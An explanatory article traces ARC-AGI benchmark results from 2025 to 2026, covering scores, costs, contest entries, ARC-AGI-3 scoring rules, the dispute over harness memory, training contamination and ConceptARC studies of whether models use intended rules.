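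Reasoning models seem to do this within their written reasoning. In excerpts that ARC Prize published, Claude Opus 4.5 writes that a proposed solution fails one of the puzzle's requirements and that it needs to look at the arrangement again. The amount of reasoning varies widely. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, and Gemini 3 Deep Think, a setting that reasons for longer, used 138,000. Most of the longer reasoning was evidently unnecessary for this puzzle, but on a harder one the extra checking can catch an error.

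Other developers ran existing models in an external loop. The company Poetiq released one for Gemini 3 Pro, and ARC Prize verified that it raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%. It also raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 a task. Poetiq reported a similar gain with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 a task. Two months later, *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reported 72.9%. Land's system collected many candidate answers from existing models and had them judged, which made it the most expensive of the leading entries.

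By July 2026 a commercial model had surpassed all of these. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, about level with the best earlier results, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

| When | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task | Tasks, and who gave the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Leading commercial models | below 5% | not given | ARC Prize |
| September 2025 | Berman's English instructions, with xAI's Grok-4 | 29.4% | not given | Berman |
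| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24.03% | $0.20 | private, contest |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | ARC Prize |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | ARC Prize |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | 54% | $31 | ARC Prize |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 | semi-private, ARC Prize |
| February 2026 | Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 | semi-private, ARC Prize |
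| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | not given | ARC Prize, via The Decoder |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, contest winner | 91.25% | not given | private, contest |

GPT-5.2 Pro matched Poetiq's score at half the cost without an outside loop. ARC Prize had expected this kind of improvement to be built into commercial models. The figures are consistent with that, but they don't show how OpenAI achieved the result.

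ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and treats cost as a key measure of efficiency. This measure is useful to anyone paying to run a model, but it differs from efficiency as Chollet defines it. The cost of a task mainly reflects the computing used to answer it, and is a poor guide to how many similar puzzles the model was trained on.

### Seven million weights

While commercial models cost dollars per puzzle to run, a few researchers built very small models instead. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million weights, and GPT-3 has 25,000 times as many. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and won first prize for the best paper of 2025.

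TRM makes up for its small size by running the same network repeatedly. It stores the question, its current answer, and a set of numbers used for intermediate working.

1. It starts with the question and an initial answer.
2. It updates the working several times, each time using the question, the current answer and the working so far.
3. It uses the updated working to revise the answer.
4. It repeats the whole cycle up to 16 times.

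A large model passes information through many different layers. TRM gets a similar depth of computation by running the same layers repeatedly, and each pass can correct a mistake from the one before.

TRM was trained on ARC puzzles but not on web text. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, wasn't trained on either beforehand. Its 76,000 weights start as random numbers, and it trains only on the puzzle it is solving, for about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card. Training searches for the shortest description of that puzzle's grids. The idea is that a description that captures the rule can be shorter than one that lists every cell, and the rule also fills in the missing grid.

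CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and about 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. These scores are low, but few, if any, neural networks have learned from less data. Apart from what its designers built into its architecture, CompressARC used only information from the puzzle it was solving.

Small networks do much better after training on ARC puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a network with 75 million weights, trained from scratch on ARC data, solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in two attempts. Training and answering together took a little over four hours on one processor. LeGris and colleagues had tested online workers on the same tasks, and they averaged 60.2% in two attempts. If the company's own figure is right, a fairly small network with no language or general knowledge can beat the average worker at ARC-AGI-1.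 On ARC-AGI-2 the same network solved about 17%, well below the average person, which suggests that much of what it had learned was specific to the older, easier puzzles.

### AlexNot, with no neural network

Nicky Case and Nora Danger built a solver, AlexNot, to see how far a program could get without a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes an evolutionary search for programs that compress the examples. Pattern-matchers based on core knowledge guide the search so it doesn't have to try every possible program.

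Compression is a way to choose between rules that fit equally well, by taking the one that is shortest to write down. In the invented puzzle, this means choosing "keep the topmost shape" over "keep the topmost shape, unless the grid is ten cells wide".

AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation tasks, a score of 13.33%. Each task took about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and cost $0.000035. Case and Danger compare this with the top three contest scores of 2025, the lowest of which was 12.64%. Those teams were working on private tasks, so the comparison is loose, but the cost differs by a factor of more than 5,000 and would still differ greatly after large corrections. A person can also read every step of a solution to see whether the program found the intended rule.

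They then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that had won in 2025, and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. They take this as a sign that the two approaches work better together, but a single score is weak evidence. When Nguyen and Trinh ran the released NVARC model repeatedly, it averaged 28.96% on the semi-private tasks. Repeated runs of the same set-up typically differed by about two points, so the combination's lead over NVARC alone could be partly luck.

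### The last contest

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) announced that 2026 would be the final year for these puzzles and that the top team would receive the grand prize. The target was still 85% on the private tasks. Each entry had twelve hours on four modest graphics processors to solve all 240 hidden tasks, an average of three minutes per task. Entries had no internet access, so they could not call commercial models.

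Nguyen and Trinh's paper, from the month before the results, shows how much work such limits require. They tried three models that anyone can download and run.

- *NVARC's grid model*, with 4 billion weights, uses test-time training. Further training on 1,920 real ARC tasks and better use of the processors raised its average from 28.96% to 33.06%.
- *Qwen3.8-27B*, a reasoning model, rose from 26.81% to 44.03%. Most of the gain came from organising the work better. The program limited how long the model could reason, gave every puzzle one long attempt before any got a second, and had the model write a Python program after each answer to check its rule on the examples.
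- *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* has 125 billion weights, divided into many small sub-networks, of which it uses only a few for each token. Removing some of the less useful ones freed memory, so more puzzles could run at once. With a tool for checking programs, it scored 56.67%, their best result.

They also had an exact comparison for the second model, which ARC Prize had measured at 42.36% without the time limit. Good organisation had therefore recovered everything lost to the time limit, but had added little beyond that.

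*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a press account of the results of 4 December, reports that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model with the support of researcher Simon Frieder, came first with 91.25%. The best score a year earlier was 24.03%. Tufa Labs came second, and the four teams shared a $150,000 bonus.

A task with several test grids can earn partial credit, so 91.25% equals 109.5 tasks out of 120. The score is about thirty points above that of the average person in the organisers' own study. Press accounts say only that Chen's system used open models, ran offline and inferred each rule from the puzzle's examples. Faisal credits the year's overall progress to symbolic reasoning and adaptation at test time, a description that covers nearly every method that had worked on ARC since 2024.

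ARC Prize had predicted much of this in December 2025, when it wrote that the remaining gap in accuracy was mainly a matter of engineering, while the gap in efficiency still needed new ideas. The engineering was done within a year, helped by much stronger open models. The contest's limits kept computing costs low but did not restrict how much training a model had received before it was entered.

### Practice on similar puzzles

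NVIDIA, whose researchers built NVARC, claims in its account of the 2025 win that ARC avoids this worry because scale and memorisation can't solve the puzzles. Yet its grid model had trained on 3.26 million generated and altered samples. Each hidden puzzle has its own rule, so none of those samples contained the answer, but that much training covers most of the ideas that puzzle designers like to use.

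ARC Prize found signs of the same thing in a commercial model. It gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids written as numbers, with a prompt that did not mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. Nothing about the number 6 suggests magenta, so the training data almost certainly included ARC material. ARC Prize concluded that models were becoming too closely fitted to both versions of the test, but it could not tell whether the developers had intended this or how much it helped.

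This is good evidence that models have seen ARC tasks in training, but weak evidence that developers cheated. The public tasks are on the web, and a model trained on the web will learn the colour code even if nobody intends it to. But four large developers now report ARC scores when they release a model, so they have a reason to train for the test deliberately.

Scores on public tasks are the least trustworthy. Poetiq noticed that many language models do significantly worse on semi-private tasks than on public ones, and The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* suggests that the likely reason is public tasks in the training data. Poetiq expected a smaller drop on ARC-AGI-2, because its public and semi-private sets are more evenly matched. It said that its own system had never trained on ARC-AGI-2 tasks, though the underlying models might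 have.

Semi-private scores are better protected but have two weaknesses. Commercial models have seen the tasks, although without the answers. Contest teams also get their semi-private scores after each run and can adjust their systems in response, and Nguyen and Trinh report on 189 such runs. The private tasks avoid both problems, which makes Chen's 91.25% stronger evidence than Claude Opus 5's 90.4%, though the scores are nearly the same. Her system is very unlikely to have memorised the answers.

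A model could still have had a lot of practice with similar rules, and a hidden set in the same format can't rule that out. It is hard to say how much such practice helps. Cognizant's network learned almost entirely from ARC data and did well on ARC-AGI-1. But Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 practice tasks from 12,000 rules, designed so that simple shortcuts would fail, and no model they trained on these tasks beat the one trained on 1,920 real tasks.

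Their artificial puzzles may have been too unlike ARC's. The grids were about twice as large, always had six colours, and usually changed size from input to output, whereas most ARC puzzles keep the same size. If so, practice helps mainly when it resembles the test, as critics of the scores suspect. The result also suggests that developers can't get a high score by training on just any large set of puzzles.

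The solvers with the least practice scored low. CompressARC, which learns from one puzzle at a time, solved about 4% of ARC-AGI-2, and AlexNot, which uses hand-written core knowledge, solved 13.33%. Both systems are far smaller than those at the top of the table, so lack of practice can't be the whole reason for their low scores. But nobody has yet built a system that reaches 90% on these puzzles with as little preparation as the people who tried them had.

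## 2026: unfamiliar games without instructions, and the dispute over how to score them

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the test, replaces grid puzzles, which give the solver all the evidence at once, with games that have no example pairs. The player has to find out by playing what the controls do and what counts as winning. The scores reported so far are easy to misread. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the test on 25 March with the words "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." By September a model had scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how much the organisers let it remember between moves.

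### One game from the first move

BP35 is one of 25 games that anyone can play online. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. She knows which keys she can press and whether she can click on cells, but not what the keys or clicks do. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help.

Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, list some of the rules that a BP35 player has to discover:

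- Pressing left moves the player's piece one cell to the left if that cell is clear.
- If a solid block is in the way, the piece stays where it is.
- While gravity points up, the piece rises if the cell above it is clear.
- Clicking on a green support removes it.

A few key presses reveal the first two. Upward gravity is stranger, and someone who never clicks won't learn about the supports. A player who has found all four can start to plan, because removing a support from above the piece lets it rise. People also make guesses based on past experience. One participant thought an object in BP35 was a teleport pipe like the ones in Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea when it behaved differently.

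BP35 has nine levels. In all the games, the first level is deliberately easy, and later levels add rules or combine old ones. Random play wins the first level of a game called ls20 once in 355 attempts. Liu and colleagues counted 320 rules that players need across the 25 games, or about 13 per game.

The designers wanted general knowledge to be of little use, so they ruled out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", according to *ARC-AGI-3*. They also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games probably shared too many rules if a single program that could play both was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

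Another 110 games are hidden, half semi-private and half private, as with ARC-AGI-2. They are harder than the public games for both people and machines, and mostly use different rules.

### Moves, squared

The score for a level compares the machine's moves with a human number of moves:

level score = (human moves / machine moves)²

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* counts only moves that act on the game, so a model can reason at any length or run its own programs without losing credit.

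Real games have at least six levels, but three are enough to show the arithmetic:

- *Level 1.* The human number is 10 moves and the machine needs 8. The square of 10/8 is 1.56, but the rules cap a level at 1.15.
- *Level 2.* The human number is 20 and the machine needs 40, so it gets (20/40)² = 0.25.
- *Level 3.* The human number is 40 and the machine needs 50, so it gets (40/50)² = 0.64.

Later levels count for more, since they require more of what the player has learned. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the game score is (1 × 1.15 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.64) / 6, or 59.5%. If the machine had got stuck on level 3, it would have scored 27.5%. Its score could not have exceeded 50% even with perfect play on the first two levels, because a game score is capped at the weighted share of levels completed. In BP35, the ninth level accounts for a fifth of the game score. The final score is the average over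 all games.

Squaring the ratio of human moves to machine moves increases the penalty for trial and error. A machine that needs ten times as many moves as a person would score 1% for the level, instead of the 10% it would get from the plain ratio. To save money, the organisers also stop a model once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level, so the slowest permitted finish scores 4%.

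(The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the cap too, which would allow 132% for a level. Its text and the scoring rules both put the limit at 115%.)

### Whose moves

The human baseline used for scoring has changed once. At launch, it came from the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and the score for each level was capped at 100%. In April 2026, ARC Prize switched to the median player and raised the cap to 115%. The September analysis of GPT-6 Astra used the median, so the launch reports and the later ones describe different versions of the rules.

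ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the change. In at least one level, an early choice could make the shortest solution impossible, and the player couldn't know which choice was right. One lucky player could therefore set a standard that others couldn't match by reasoning. The old cap also meant that a player who easily beat the human number on every level but one still finished below 100%.

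The median is taken over the people who completed the level. If their number is even, it is the higher of the two middle move counts. Suppose five people complete a level in 25, 30, 40, 55 and 90 moves, and a machine needs 50. The machine scores 36% under the launch rules, which compare it with the player who needed 30 moves, and 64% under the present rules, which compare it with the player who needed 40.

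ARC Prize put the overall effect at about half a percentage point, but the scores of the four models it had tested at launch changed by less. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 0.37% to 0.40%, and Grok 4.20 from zero to 0.10%. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. A more lenient rule can't lower a score, so something else must also have changed.

The claim that humans score 100% is harder to defend. ARC Prize had shown only that at least two people completed every game, after it revised or dropped the games for which this wasn't true. Its table of the public games shows that players completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten players finished r11l, but only two of fourteen finished BP35. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The 100% claim still had an effect, and in July Alberto wrote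 in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%.

The 100% is a pooled panel's score, like Ann, Ben and Cora's ten out of ten in the first section, while the 0.26% is a single machine's. momom2, a pseudonymous critic who had read the technical paper, called the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that the organisers had picked their measures to get a striking result. That is a fair criticism of the slogan, because one person can score well below 100%. Someone who finishes a level in twice the median number of moves gets 25% for it, and someone who gives up gets nothing. But in March a tester at 48% was still far ahead of a model at 0.5%, even if the model's score came from harder games.

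### From 0.5% to 99.9%

In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (Kamradt, 2026) describes ARC Prize's review of 160 runs and the reasoning the models wrote during play. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* links the scores to three recurring errors: the models misread local effects, settled on the wrong level of abstraction, and failed to generalise.

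These invented examples illustrate the errors in BP35. After a click makes a support vanish, a model might infer that the aim is to remove all the supports. It might list every cell that changed colour without inferring that there is gravity. Or it might work out how the supports matter on the first level, then start from scratch on the second.

Scores stayed low until July and then rose very quickly. The table gives results with two kinds of harness. A harness is the software that feeds a model its observations, keeps its memory and passes on its moves. The standard harness is the same for every developer and carries forward only what the model writes down. A provider adapter uses the memory features that the developer built for its own model.

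| When | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | not given | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| By May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | not given | Kamradt |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | not given | Alberto |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not given | The Decoder |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not given | The Decoder |
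| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given | Faisal |

Claude Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the record and solved five games that no model had solved before. It rewrote some of them in algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections by itself. ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning, but The Decoder raised the possibility that Anthropic had trained the model on similar games, since it developed Opus 5 after their format became public.

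Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, gives this some support. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, a statistical tie with two other models, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks training on that kind of game would produce this pattern, though the results can't establish what Anthropic did. As with the older puzzles, keeping the games hidden guards against memorised solutions but not against practice on similar games.

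### Notes in shorthand

GPT-6 Astra doubled the record again in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reproduces some of the notes Astra carried from move to move, which look like a mixture of algebra and program code. "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is a three-step plan for two mechanisms, identified by their colour numbers, 8 and 10. "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records where the player is, that it is carrying nothing and that it faces west. Nobody had taught Astra a notation for these games. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely.

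A more elaborate harness called PRO-LONG also let Astra write and run code, and Astra built its own tools for each game. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict where patrols would go. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. The testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined work of the model and its tools.

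People seem to track the rules more loosely than models do. Liu and colleagues had players think aloud, and in half of the successful human runs the player described some rule only roughly. One player in the maze game said that an enemy followed her path, and planned to lead it on a detour without working out how far behind it was. Rough descriptions appeared in only 14.3% of the successful model runs they compared. In the same game, one of those models recorded a patrol's route as a list of five row numbers. The players were also more likely than the models to try things without a definite guess in mind. The comparison is loose because a person's speech and a model's writing are different kinds of record, and the models were using special harnesses.

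### A prediction that failed

In August 2025, after a preview with a handful of games, ARC Prize wrote that counting moves revealed "a clear divide" between people and machines. The winning program, StochasticGoose, used a small network that had learned to predict which moves would change the picture, then tried a great many of them. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected the divide to last. It thought that even a machine that could finish a game might need far more moves than a person to explore it.

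With the provider adapter and the most reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize acknowledged that its hypothesis had been wrong about the leading models. It now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model either doesn't understand a game or plays it in about as few moves as people do. The hypothesis still holds for programs that search by brute force.

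This result is important for the second standard in the first section, which is to match human accuracy with as little experience as humans need. If experience means moves in a new game, Astra went well past that standard. momom2 had objected that the scoring prevents any measurement of superhuman play. The score alone could not have shown Astra's result because it is capped at 100% for each game, but move counts have no such cap.

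The comparison still favours the machine in one respect. Testers had about twenty minutes for each game and earned $5 for completing it, however many moves they used, so it made sense for them to press a key and see what happened. A model is scored on its moves but not on its thinking time, so it makes sense for it to think for a long time first. Nobody has tested how many moves people would need if they had hours per game and a reward for using few. The median is also a modest standard, since half of the people who finished a level did at least as well.

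Astra's best run also cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus the bonus. The count of moves starts at zero for all players, regardless of what they learned beforehand.

### What a model may remember

Most of the argument over these scores concerns memory. OpenAI objected to the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each move, but the harness discarded that reasoning after every move and kept only a record of the moves and some brief notes. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the record could hold no more than 42 screens.

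OpenAI reran the public games with two features it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, compaction, replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much, because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch every turn.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the scores aren't comparable because the first comes from the public games and the second from the harder semi-private ones. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. OpenAI's experiment is much better evidence of how the harness affects scores than of which company had the better model.

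ARC Prize replied that it tests every model in the same way so that the comparison is fair. Chollet then partly conceded, saying he would accept general settings that any customer can switch on but not harnesses made for the benchmark. He granted that letting each developer choose its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable as long as the settings and the cost are reported.

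ARC Prize has published both kinds of score since September. Astra's results show that forgetting made the model perform worse and use more tokens. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much it reasoned. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. In games it solved both ways, it used about half as many tokens with the adapter.

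The adapter allows a fairer comparison with people, because the human testers also remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The standard harness is better for comparing developers, and ARC Prize argues that a truly general system should manage with it. But a low score with the standard harness may mean that the model failed to work out the rules, or that it worked them out but didn't write them down well enough, which is a failure of note-taking rather than abstraction.

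### Harnesses made for the games

Chollet excludes harnesses that people design for these games, and *ARC-AGI-3* explains why. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. One harness, from Duke University, let the model write Python code to search its own history. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with the Duke harness. In BP35, it scored 0.0% both ways. The paper presents this as clear evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games.

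The evidence is weaker than that. The Decoder described the 97.1% on TR87 as a score on a known game, but the paper doesn't list TR87 among the three games the researchers targeted. If TR87 was new to them, the harness worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another. BP35 is also hard for people. Only two finished it, whereas six of the twelve who tried TR87 did. Results from two games and one model can't show whether the harness fails to generalise or BP35 is just difficult.

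The paper also concludes from this result that reading the screen was not what held models back, but others disagree. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, although it had scored 0.4% on the hidden grid games. The comparison is inexact because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial and the hidden games are harder than the public ones. Even so, it suggests that part of the difficulty in early 2026 was seeing the board rather than finding the rules. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* makes the same claim in its subtitle, "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". Language models may have had similar trouble seeing the older puzzles.

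Harnesses improved a great deal during the year, and their designs reflect different views of what a model needs. One called VISTA stores what the model has seen so that the model can look it up later. *Schema* (2026) describes another, in which the model writes a program that imitates the game. Liu and colleagues report that the best harnesses do so well on the public games that these have little value left as a test. But the hidden games are not available for general academic use, so *Schema* could report results only on the public ones.

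Those results are poor evidence of adaptation to anything new. ARC Prize showed this with a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves. The contest is a stricter test because its games are hidden. In November, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reported an official contest score of 16.53 for its system, which ran under a nine-hour limit without internet access. According to ARC Prize, one of the June prize-winners had found that his results on the public games poorly predicted his place in the contest.

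### The results of 4 December

ARC Prize released its results for the year on 4 December. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, using the provider adapter, and scored 70.3% with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%. Because a model could score that high while relying on its own notes, the standard harness seems less prohibitive than it did in July.

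Tufa Labs won the offline contest with 72.56%. The team had also led in June with a program called The Duck, which ran a fairly small open model on the contest's own hardware. The Duck turned the state of the game into Python variables, wrote some code, made a move and checked the result. It could view the board as a picture, as text or in enlarged sections. The team found that its hand-built tools made the model perform worse, and that most of its gains came from images and better models.

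Tufa Labs' program, which runs without the internet, scored an impressive 72.56%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. But the two scores don't measure the same thing, because Tufa Labs built its program for these games and could improve it over several months, while the official tests are meant to measure models that nobody has prepared for them. Faisal adds that nobody has yet claimed the contest's $700,000 grand prize. Alexis Fox, who had helped build the Duke harness, and her colleagues won first place for best paper. Their method lets a model use code to search the complete history of what it has seen and done.

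### A moving target

The series now has three tests. Each was hard for the models of its day, and when models began to pass one, another followed. Readers may naturally suspect that the designers choose each test because machines fail it, and that no result would satisfy them.

ARC Prize concedes much of this. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the series as measuring the gap between AI and human-level general intelligence, and calls that gap "definitionally a moving target". ARC Prize also says it made clear at the launch that a perfect score would not prove the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

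Some of the publicity was less careful. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* repeated the organisers' claim in its headline and reported Chollet's view that any rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. In April, ARC Prize wrote that AGI did not yet exist and called its data on human players "the receipt". After Astra scored 99.9%, it described the result as meaningful progress but not AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, all of which was equally true in April. Chollet's prediction is consistent with what ARC Prize said in September, but anyone who took the earlier low scores as proof of a deep gap should accept the high scores as evidence that it had narrowed.

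The suspicion is justified for starting scores. If designers look for tasks that people can do and machines can't, a score near zero on the first day mainly shows that they found such tasks. It is little evidence of how machines compare with people over all tasks, since nobody was collecting games that machines find easy and people find impossible. The selection for human ability is documented, because the designers excluded any game that fewer than two people could finish. The paper also describes tests against random play and some early trials with AI systems, but no rule that a leading model had to fail each game.

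Results from after the release are different, because the organisers fixed the hidden games before Astra played them and so could not have chosen them to make it fail or succeed. A rise from 0.5% to 62.7% on those games, or to 99.9% with better memory, is real evidence of a new ability, though, as usual, practice on similar games may explain some of it. Each test has also lasted less time than the one before. Scores took five years to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1, about sixteen months at most on ARC-AGI-2, and just over five months on ARC-AGI-3, if the result with the adapter counts.

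The definition requires AGI to be able to acquire *any* skill that a person can, so a single test that people pass and machines fail is enough to show that machines haven't got there. The series can therefore keep revealing shortfalls for as long as there are any, but it can't show that machines have caught up, however many of its tests they pass.

Faisal reports that ARC Prize aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require solvers to come up with new ideas, not just apply known ones. In September, ARC Prize had said it was exploring open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. Case and Danger have sketched how their solver AlexNot might be extended to a test of open-ended innovation.

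Setting a human standard for such a test may be difficult. The first three versions all relied on untrained people being able to pass them, usually within minutes. Original ideas are rarer, and ten members of the public in a testing centre may not produce one in twenty minutes. The organisers will have to either find kinds of invention that are common among ordinary people or compare machines with a much smaller group.

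## 2023 to 2026: whether models solve puzzles with the concepts people use

A model that scores 90% on ARC-AGI-2 has drawn the right grids, but the score doesn't show which rules it followed. It may have used shortcuts such as "keep the shape with the largest number", just as a network could do well on RAVEN without seeing the grid. Since 2023, researchers, many of them at the Santa Fe Institute, have studied how often models rely on such shortcuts and whether people do too.

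### Thirty tries at one concept

Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, put into practice Odouard and Mitchell's earlier advice to test each concept with many puzzles. They chose 16 concepts, including "inside and outside", "same and different" and "count", and wrote ten ARC-style puzzles for each by hand. Every puzzle has three test grids, so a solver gets 30 chances to use each concept. Three of the puzzles about sameness have these rules:

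- Keep only the objects that have the same shape.
- Keep only the lines that run in the same direction.
- A grey line divides the grid in two. If the two parts are identical, copy both, and otherwise copy only the left one.

A program that solves the first puzzle by comparing outlines could easily fail the third. The puzzles are designed to be easy for people. Many original ARC tasks are not easy, so a solver's failure could mean either that it lacks the concept or that the task is too complicated.

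The 415 people in the study had three guesses at each test grid and averaged 91% across the concepts. Johan Sokrates Wind's winning program from 2020 averaged 51%, the runner-up 28% and GPT-4 19%. People scored at least 83% on every concept, while Wind's program ranged from 23% on "copy" to 77% on "extend to boundary". People's mistakes were often near misses. One participant correctly copied an object into a rectangle but deleted the original.

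The human average is slightly inflated. Moskvichev and colleagues excluded 12 of their 482 recruits for failing very simple puzzles, and another 55 for empty or nonsensical explanations such as "Nice". This was sensible, because recruits could finish faster by pretending to fail a puzzle than by trying to solve it, but models are not excluded from comparisons for poor explanations. A few of the puzzles also turned out to have more than one reasonable answer, or to allow a shortcut such as copying the input.

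### Asking for the rule

By 2025, the best models were about as accurate as people on these puzzles. In a study that first appeared that October, Beger and colleagues gave the 480 test grids to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had one attempt and had to give both its answer grid and the rule it used, stated in words. The models received the grids as either digits or pictures, and worked with or without Python. The human figures came from unpublished data from the 2023 study, in which people saw pictures.

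When the puzzles were given as digits, o3 solved 77.1%, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2% with a medium amount of reasoning and no Python. People solved 73% on their first guess. Claude would have scored 72.5% if the researchers had accepted correct grids in the wrong format. Access to Python did not help on the digit versions, and Claude and Gemini scored about five points lower with it.

The researchers sorted the rules into intended, unintended (fitting the examples but missing the concept) and incorrect. One person classified each rule, another reviewed it, and the team discussed disagreements. When four of the researchers independently sorted the same 192 rules, any two agreed 84.8% of the time on average, so differences of a few points mean little. The table shows the rules behind the correct answers. The models received the puzzles as digits and could use Python.

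| Rule given with a correct grid | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 72.7% | 80.3% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Unintended | 20.9% | 9.5% | 19.7% | 3.2% |
| Incorrect | 6.3% | 9.1% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Missing or too unclear to judge | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 18.8% |

Beger and colleagues emphasise that about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. But people did not state the intended rule more often than the models did. The difference comes from the fifth of human rules that nobody could classify, which are not counted in the 7%. If these were unintended or incorrect as often as the clear ones, the human figure would be about 9%. If all of them were, it would be 26%, nearly the same as o3's. The true figure is probably much closer to 9%, since people who write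 something vague after a correct answer usually haven't bothered to explain it. Still, the human advantage is less certain than it appears from the 27% and 7% figures.

### A rule about density

In one ConceptARC puzzle, shapes overlap as if stacked, and the solver must identify the bottom one. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of cells of that colour divided by the area of the smallest rectangle that contains them.

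An invented grid shows why this works. A solid blue square, three cells by three, lies on a solid red square, five by five.

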